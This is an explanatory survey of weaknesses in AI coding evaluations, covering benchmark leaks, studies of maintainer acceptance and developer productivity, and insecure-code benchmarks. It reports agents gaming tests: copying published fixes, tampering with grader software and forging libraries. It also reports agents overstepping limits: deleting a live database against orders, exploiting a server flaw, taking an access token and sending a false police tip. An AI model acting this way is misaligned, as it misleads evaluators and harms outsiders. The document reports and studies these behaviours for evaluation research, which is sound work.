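### Closing the network on SWE-Bench Pro

SpecBench's agents had to build programs from scratch, whereas the fixes for SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are already public. Dan and colleagues cut off network access after finding that a leading model had solved 351 tasks by copying solutions word for word from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on the original 731-task benchmark.

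Some of the 114 losses could be bad luck, since an agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time. A comparison that starts only from passes can't show failures that turn into passes. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another team's repair of the benchmark, offers a better check because it shows changes in both directions. Luck alone should produce roughly equal numbers of each, but Dan and colleagues report that blocking leaks there turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

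An audit by the coding company Cursor, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), found a similar pattern. Jain had a model read 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Sealing the project history and restricting the network lowered Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0%. The agent had therefore copied the fix on about 55 of every 100 tasks, but it solved only about 14 fewer when it couldn't copy. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also found that reward hacking generally increased from one model release to the next on five agent benchmarks, up to the releases just before GPT-6 Astra and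 Claude Fable 5.1.

Blocking every route to an answer is hard. At the AI company Poolside, one training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by about 20% over a weekend, to roughly 64%. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (2026), Adams, Patankar and Martin traced the jump to later fixes left in the project history inside the test environment. After they removed these fixes, agents looked for answers on GitHub, and when they blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and other code sites. The finished model, Laguna M.1, scored 49.2% with the history cleaned, according to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

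The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also blocked GitHub and hid the project history. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that stronger models may find other ways around these restrictions. Dan and colleagues therefore block all network access except to the server that runs the model. When the network was open, 32 of 642 Opus 5 runs contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the project they were meant to repair.

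### Grading in a clean copy

An agent without network access can still change the machine it works on. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its hidden tests in the same sandbox the agent had just used. The grader restored the test files but not the software that runs them. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that got full marks by tampering with that software, without fixing any code.

V2 grades only the agent's patch, in a fresh copy of the project, so changes the agent made outside the patch have no effect. This method caught real cases as well as the staged one. When some agents couldn't download a software library their code needed, they built a fake version outside the patch. Gemini 3.8 Flash did something like this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling also faked a library. All these solutions passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed in the clean copy.

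Testing a patch in a clean copy still doesn't catch a forgery in the patch itself, such as an imitation of a missing library, so Dan and colleagues search patches for signs of forgery. Passing the test also doesn't show whether the agent worked out the fix or copied it.

### Reading the trajectory

Finding copied work requires reading what the agent did, and trajectories are long, so evaluators usually give this job to model judges. CAISI's review tool shows several judges the trajectory, the score, the intended solution and a list of known cheats with examples. Each judge rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a detection when the average is at least 5. People then checked the successful cases that CAISI reported.

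*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used the majority vote of three judges. Human reviewers agreed with the vote 87.8% of the time on whether an agent had attempted a shortcut, and 82.3% of the time on whether the attempt had succeeded. This agreement is high enough to establish that a behaviour is common, but a reported rate of 10% is less convincing because it is smaller than the rate of disagreement.

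Adams and colleagues point out that judges can also miss tricks that nobody has described to them. A model can also reproduce a memorized fix without any suspicious action, leaving a trace only if its written reasoning mentions the memory. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts in 89 test environments and automatically detects when an agent takes one, so it doesn't rely on a judge's opinion. It reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts but not of others.

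### When looking up a fix is cheating

Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to recreate a program for drawing realistic light. It found a similar, well-known program on its author's website and used it as inspiration without copying it directly. The researchers were reluctant to call this cheating, because relating a new problem to one already solved is an important engineering skill.

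Copying the official fix for the task is different, because a programmer facing a new bug has no official fix to copy. We therefore learn little from a test that allows copying about how an agent would handle a new bug. CAISI's definition of cheating depends on what the evaluator meant to measure, and it doesn't try to establish whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. This makes sense for judging a score, but to judge the agent's conduct we also need to know what its instructions said.

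Ludwig and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by running three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The default instructions neither allowed nor forbade looking up solutions. The alternative instructions told the agent to write its own solution, without using the project's later code or a memorised fix. The table shows the share of runs that solved the task, with the share that attempted a shortcut in brackets.

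| Model | Default instructions, network open | Default instructions, network blocked | Told to write its own solution, network open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% (60.7%) | 71.2% (58.7%) | 73.4% (14.2%) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 87.7% (84.7%) | 75.1% (83.3%) | 75.3% (9.8%) |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 89.6% (90.1%) | 76.9% (91.0%) | 76.9% (13.8%) |

Blocking the network lowered the scores but hardly changed how often agents looked for a shortcut. The added instruction lowered the scores by a similar amount and stopped most of the attempts. Apparently, many of these agents were looking for shortcuts that nobody had told them to avoid. On DeepSWE, whose tasks have no published fix to copy, 55.5% to 89.1% of runs with the default instructions and an open network still included an attempt to find a shortcut, but at most 7.7% passed with the help of a shortcut.

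Instructions can't replace a locked environment, because some agents ignore them. Poolside's rule against copying reduced copying in its most affected model but didn't end it, though the rule did make it fairer to fail an agent that copied. Rules can also be too strict. CAISI told agents in a security test not to look up further details of a software flaw, then realised that this seemed to rule out downloading the program's source code, which a human researcher would normally do. It rewrote the rule to allow the download.

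In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine recent coding models on 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui had removed the later history and blocked the network, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still searched for one, in the project's stored history or elsewhere on the machine. The models searched mostly on the harder tasks, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui suggests that models learn this habit in training environments that leak answers. That is plausible, but the study covered only finished models, not their training.

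Gui counts recalling a fix from training as honest work, but Ludwig and colleagues count writing code from a remembered fix as a shortcut, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Cheating also depends on the setting. While Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no cheating in Gui's sealed environment, where agents could read files but not change them, it retrieved most of its successful fixes in Cursor's test, where it had access to the history and the web. Jain found that attempts to cheat became more frequent when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

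## METR's studies: is passing code accepted, and does it save time?

A coding agent can pass fair tests honestly and still write code that a project's developers don't want. The code may be hard to read, depart from the project's conventions or break something the tests don't cover. Even good code saves no time if a developer takes longer to get it from the agent than to write it themselves. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has studied both problems with working programmers. It asked the maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes to accept, to review agents' patches. It also ran two trials comparing how long developers took with and without AI.

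### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The agents ran on five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

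METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the bug, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any other pull request. They accepted it or asked for changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it. For its main analysis, METR used only patches that had passed the hidden tests and assumed the maintainers would have rejected the rest.

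Maintainers differ in what they will accept, so a rejected patch isn't always bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the human-written reference patches, which the projects had all accepted years earlier. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They seem to have objected mostly to details, since on average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being acceptable.

METR therefore treated 68% as full marks:

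adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment because every reference patch passes the hidden tests.

Even with this allowance, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher on the hidden tests than with the maintainers (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so no single project accounts for it.

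The 68% is a rough figure because it comes from only 47 human patches. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 55% and 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Even at 55%, the average gap would be about 16 points.

### What the maintainers objected to

Some objections concerned code quality, such as long-winded code or a style that didn't match the project's. More serious objections were that the patch broke other code or didn't fix the bug properly. The last objection is the most worrying for the benchmark, because the hidden tests exist to catch incorrect fixes.

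The problems with the patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the bug. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted only slightly more often than its predecessor's, but many of them failed only on code quality, whereas the earlier model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 had about as many passing patches as the two newest Claude models (61, against 60 and 63), but its code quality was substantially worse.

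METR also converted the results into a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the hidden tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both numbers are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are short and similar in length, but the difference between them seems too large to be noise.

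It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Scores on the hidden tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at release are compared. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test scores. METR treats the trend as weak evidence.

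### One attempt, old bugs and older models

The agents had one attempt and never saw the reviews. A human contributor would normally revise the code after reading the maintainer's comments, and many complaints about style look easy to fix that way, or with clearer instructions at the start. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Its result is evidence against reading a score of 60% as meaning that an agent could take over 60% of a project's bug reports.

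The reviews also differed from normal ones. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues, without the automated checks that usually run tests and flag style errors on each new submission. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches themselves, which favoured the agents. Some maintainers may have recognised the human patches, since these were already part of their projects. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

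The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later models may do better. Claude Fable 5's score of less than 50% on FrontierCode, which also grades code quality, suggests that a gap remains. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Neither test repeats METR's review by maintainers.

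OpenAI had found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, so METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests also needs checking. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%), far below the 59.4% of tasks that OpenAI had judged faulty in its sample.

Part of the difference is in what each team counted. METR asked whether a failed patch was good, while OpenAI asked whether a task's description and tests were fair. A patch can fail an unfair test and also have a real bug. The samples differed too. OpenAI had reviewed only tasks that o3 struggled with. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, covered only three projects, and weren't chosen at random. Even a random sample of 27 issues would be too small to settle the matter, because the true rate could be anywhere from near zero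 to about 19%.

Correcting for a 3.7% error rate hardly changes METR's results, but a much higher rate would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the hidden tests on about a third of the issues. If maintainers would have accepted one in five of those failed patches, its adjusted acceptance rate would rise by about 10 points, which would close a good part of the gap.

### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

An agent can be useful without producing a finished patch, because a developer can correct its work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports METR's randomised trial of whether this saves time. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

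Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long they worked on each task, including any changes that reviewers asked for. The trial measured

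S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (S = +19%). The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

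Earlier field experiments had found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they counted things like lines of code or pull requests. Those counts can rise because AI writes longer code or because developers split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define the tasks before the coin flip. In the trial's data, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without permission to use AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when AI was allowed. Counting lines would therefore have suggested that AI made them more productive.

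Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly using 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, mixed or unclear evidence for nine, and evidence against six. Many of the likely causes were specific to work on big, demanding projects that the developers already knew well. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although those whose subscription METR supplied received basic training. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a larger trial, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company, which found an average productivity gain of 26%. Most of the gain went to junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

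The maintainer study makes the slowdown a little less surprising. Leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, as judged by hidden tests, but developers in the trial had to satisfy a reviewer. If a patch passes the tests but isn't yet acceptable, someone has to spend time fixing it.

### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. It included ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and explains why the team doesn't trust them.

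| Group | Estimated change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero. Taken at face value, the results are compatible with a large time saving or a small slowdown.

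The main problem was that by late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The trial required them to work without it for about half their tasks, and a growing share of those METR approached refused. Those who refused probably expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which likely discouraged participation too.

Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

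Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, six would take 1.9 hours each and the other four half an hour each, cutting the total from 20 hours to 13.4, a saving of 33%. If the developer withholds the four tasks where AI helps most, the trial would measure a saving of only 5% on the remaining six. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the developer chooses which tasks to submit before they are assigned.

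Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. If an agent runs for an hour while its user fixes another bug, it isn't obvious how much of that hour to count toward each task. Comparing times also ignores that the quality of the finished work sometimes differed, for instance in how many tests the developer wrote.

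METR believes that the missing people and tasks make the estimates too low, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is plausible. The refusals are a sign of how much developers valued the tools, but don't measure time saved. Developers in the first trial also believed that AI was making them faster, but they took longer with it.

### Six other ways to measure the gain

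METR listed six ways to continue the research. Each avoids some of these problems, usually at the price of another.

| Design | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people may agree to work without AI and keep to the rules | Expensive, and a few intense days may not resemble ordinary work |
| Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing | Developers have less reason to pick tasks according to how much AI would help | More may refuse to join, and small effects are harder to detect |
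| Giving everyone the same task | Developers can't hold back the tasks where AI helps most | The task may not resemble their own work |
| Records of ordinary work | Large amounts of data, and nobody has to give up AI | People and firms that use AI may differ from those that don't |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can cover people inside AI companies | People misjudge how much time they save |
| Tests of agents working alone | Easy to repeat with each new model | They don't measure a person's time |

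METR has since published a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. Each was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

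Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the most obvious reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot measured only how much better one model was than another, not how much time either would save someone who had been working without AI. It also used a single task, making code faster, so its results are weak evidence about fixing bugs in an old project.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April. It asked how AI had changed their speed and, separately, the value of their work. If someone uses AI to build a data dashboard in a tenth of the time but wouldn't have built it without AI, the gain in value is small. The median respondent reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

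There are good reasons to think these answers are too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

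### What companies' records show

Researchers can study records of ordinary work without asking anyone to give up AI or guess how much it helped. One attempt from February 2026, listed in METR's *Notes*, used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the time saved. Other researchers have started from the amount of code that companies produce.

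Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimated what that implies for a researcher's total output using a standard economic formula, U = M^β, where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If the new code is 1.83 times as wordy, a rough central figure from METR's first trial, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times, and the formula gives about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

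METR also examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that estimates of this speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment also concerns the whole company's progress, which depends on computing power and many other things besides how quickly its staff write code.

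The broadest field evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which covers about 300 million work events from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of issues they resolved, which counts work only once it is in use, showed no statistically significant increase, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The issues hadn't become noticeably bigger either, judging by a model's predictions of how long each would take.

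Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments after the agents arrived, and a larger share of changes went back for revision. This fits what METR's maintainers did with patches that had passed every test. The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in similar ways. It also averages over everyone in a firm, including people who rarely used the tools, and the data end before the models of mid-2026 came out.

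More recent figures support the same conclusion but deserve more caution. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites May 2026 data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

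## Insecure code and unintended actions: harms a passing test can miss

Code that works can still let an attacker in, and an agent can finish its task but do damage along the way. Neither harm depends on reward hacking. Suppose a coding agent adds a page to the booking program where travellers upload a photo of their passport. The page may pass every functional test even though anyone who changes a number in its web address can see a stranger's passport. Or the page may be safe, but the agent deleted last month's bookings while testing it. Evaluators have to attack the finished program to find the first problem, and check what else the agent did to find the second.

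### SusVibes: separate tests for function and security

Vibe coding means telling an agent what software to build and accepting the result with little or no review. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that measures how secure such code is. Its 186 tasks come from Python projects in which a programmer wrote a feature with a security hole that someone later repaired. For each task, the researchers went back to the version before the repair, removed the feature and asked an agent to write it. The request describes what the feature should do but doesn't mention the hole.

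Hidden functional tests check whether the feature works, and hidden security tests check whether the old vulnerability has returned. The team kept a task only if the original code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. People then read every security test and rewrote those that only one particular repair could pass, a flaw that had undermined many SWE-bench tasks.

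A program that does nothing can pass security tests, so an agent could score well on those tests alone without completing the task. SusVibes therefore reports the share of tasks that pass the functional tests and the share that pass both the functional and security tests. Using the SWE-agent harness, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. About 79% of its working solutions were therefore insecure.

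The team tried four models in three harnesses, and no combination produced code that was both working and secure for more than 12.9% of tasks. A more capable model wasn't necessarily much safer. In the OpenHands harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced working code for 19.9% of tasks and Gemini 3 Pro for 50.5%, but the share of tasks with working code that was also secure rose only from 8.1% to 10.8%.

In one task, an agent wrote a password check for Django. Its function gave the right results but returned too quickly when an account had no usable password. An attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist, then target those people with fake emails. An ordinary functional test wouldn't catch this because it checks the result, not how long it took.

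### LSCBench: attacks on running programs

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LSCBench, a newer and larger benchmark that covers seven programming languages. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks, in which the agent has to fill in the missing function, rewrite the whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the project. Again, the instructions describe only what the code should do.

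Many of the vulnerabilities came from an existing collection whose security tests the team found unusable. Some tests only searched the text of the code, so a solution could pass by including certain comments. Security experts rewrote the tests so that each one attacks the running program. To check the new tests, the team pasted the official repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how a program runs, and required the tests to reject this version.

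Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks, the highest share, and the other agents did so for 16.4% to 24.7%. The best model succeeded at all three versions of a task for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities. An agent that avoids a vulnerability once may introduce it when it has to write more or less of the surrounding code.

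The agents did best on memory safety, such as checking that data fits into the space reserved for it. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts on these tasks produced code that worked and was secure. The figure was 0.7% for tasks where the program could reveal information it should withhold, though these tasks were based on only eight vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents check memory as part of writing careful code, but don't account for who will use the program and how someone might attack it.

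These tasks can fairly be read as measuring whether an agent can infer a security policy, or would ask about one, as well as whether it can write the code. One could object, as with some SWE-bench tasks, that the agent had no way of knowing what the tests required. But many real requests also don't say which information is confidential, and that omission doesn't make the program any safer.

Other failures are harder to excuse. Kimi K3 had to rebuild a file that imports archives containing settings in YAML, a common text format. It used a YAML reader that let an uploaded file determine which objects the program creates, which can give an attacker control. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose a restricted reader and passed all the tests.

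Remembering a project's code can also hurt an agent here because, unlike on SWE-bench, the version it remembers may predate the fix. Experts audited 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's published code, including the vulnerability.

These rates don't measure the share of all agent-written code that is insecure, because every task concerns code that people had already got wrong, and LSCBench favoured difficult cases. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code in 86.7% of runs on a different set of 48 tasks. Code that passes may still be insecure, because the tests check only for particular vulnerabilities.

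### Does asking for secure code help?

In all three studies, researchers also tried asking for more attention to security. The SusVibes agents already had a general security reminder in their instructions, so the team tried two stronger measures. They had the agent first choose likely weaknesses from a list, or told it which type of weakness to avoid. For LSCBench, Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional.

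| Benchmark and model | Extra help | Working code | Working and secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | Team names the weakness | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | One-sentence reminder | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| LSCBench, GLM-5.3 | One-sentence reminder | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
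| LSCBench, Qwen3.8-Max | One-sentence reminder | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| LSCBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro | One-sentence reminder | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
| 48 other tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Request for secure code | 94.2% → 88.8% | 86.7% → 87.9% |

The reminder helped three of the four models on LSCBench a great deal, with little or no loss of function, so users have good reason to include one. Even with it, every model left more than half of the tasks unsolved or insecure, and the reminder hardly helped with confidential information.

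The results for Sonnet 5.5 show why evaluators should report both rates. Its score on the security tests alone rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but it broke more features, and its joint score improved by only about three runs out of 240 (five runs on each of 48 tasks).

Agents also copy insecure patterns from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair were identical, but similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version than in the other. With the less secure examples, the agents' rate of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. Telling agents to be careful reduced the copying but didn't stop it, and telling them to follow the project's existing style made it worse.

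When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. They could evidently recognize many of these flaws but hadn't avoided them while writing the code. A separate security review, perhaps by a second model, therefore seems worth trying. The experiment doesn't show how useful such a review would be in practice, because it included only code already known to be vulnerable. A reviewer that also flagged a lot of safe code would take up developers' time.

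### Damage during the work

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then reported that the data was unrecoverable, but restoring an earlier version worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. With that separation, an agent working on the test database can't delete customer records even if it doesn't follow an instruction.

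An agent can also harm people uninvolved in its task. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of action that its Claude models had taken on real websites and servers. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. The examples below also draw on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) and Park's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026).

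| Kind of action | Example | Where such cases occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server | Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's analysis tool, so it used a flaw elsewhere on the university's server | Web-search and science benchmarks, internal tests |
| Submitting a sensitive form | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about a homicide | Benchmarks for using computers and websites, internal use |
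| Reaching data behind a token or fee | Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried its database without paying | A benchmark of exam questions, internal use |
| Getting around limits in a tool for fetching web pages | Several models shortened web addresses that were too long for the tool | Internal use |

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". When Claude can't complete a task as instructed, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. A grader that looked only at the final answer could easily reward this.

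### The false police tip

The tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms.

On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved homicides. In the tip form, it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

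Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had never reached investigators. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

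The delay had much to do with the order in which Anthropic checked its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during security tests. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident shortly before. Anthropic looked for other serious cases first and checked supposedly lower-risk tests, such as the one on random web pages, later. But a test that is low-risk for the company can still affect a stranger who receives a message from it.

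Anthropic judged that all the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and that, as far as it knew, none involved customer data. It also said Claude seemed to be producing example content for the task, not trying to mislead the police. Even if so, the police received what looked like a witness statement. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that a spam filter, rather than any safeguard at Anthropic, kept the tip from doing more harm. Impact assessments should therefore consider what the same action would usually cause, as well as what happened this time.

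Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's assessment. The company withheld the organisations' names and some details, at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification.

### Live websites or replicas

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also moved some public benchmarks offline and stopped running others. These changes protect outsiders but make some abilities harder to test.

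The usual alternative is a replica, an evaluator-controlled copy of a website. A false tip sent to a replica reaches nobody, and the evaluator can reset the site after each run. But a replica may behave differently from the original. In one of Anthropic's tests on real websites, the task was to fill out a form and stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form because it expected another page asking for confirmation. A replica with such a page would have hidden the problem.

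Web search is especially hard to reproduce because the agent may need any page on the internet. According to Park's summary, AI companies have therefore normally run public search benchmarks on the live web. A company that switches to a replica can no longer compare its results directly with those of the other companies.

Repeating a test increases the risk to outsiders. Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to find rare behaviour. If an agent sends an unwanted message once in every 1,000 runs, 2,000 runs will produce two on average, sent to people who never agreed to take part.

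A compromise would be to let agents read live pages but block them from submitting anything. That would have stopped the false tip. It might not have stopped Claude from querying the state agency's database, because Claude was only trying to read data. Clearer instructions would also help. Anthropic believes that stating the permitted actions and websites might have prevented some of the failures. But users often give vague instructions, so evaluators also need to know what an agent does when the limits aren't stated.

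### Counting harmful actions

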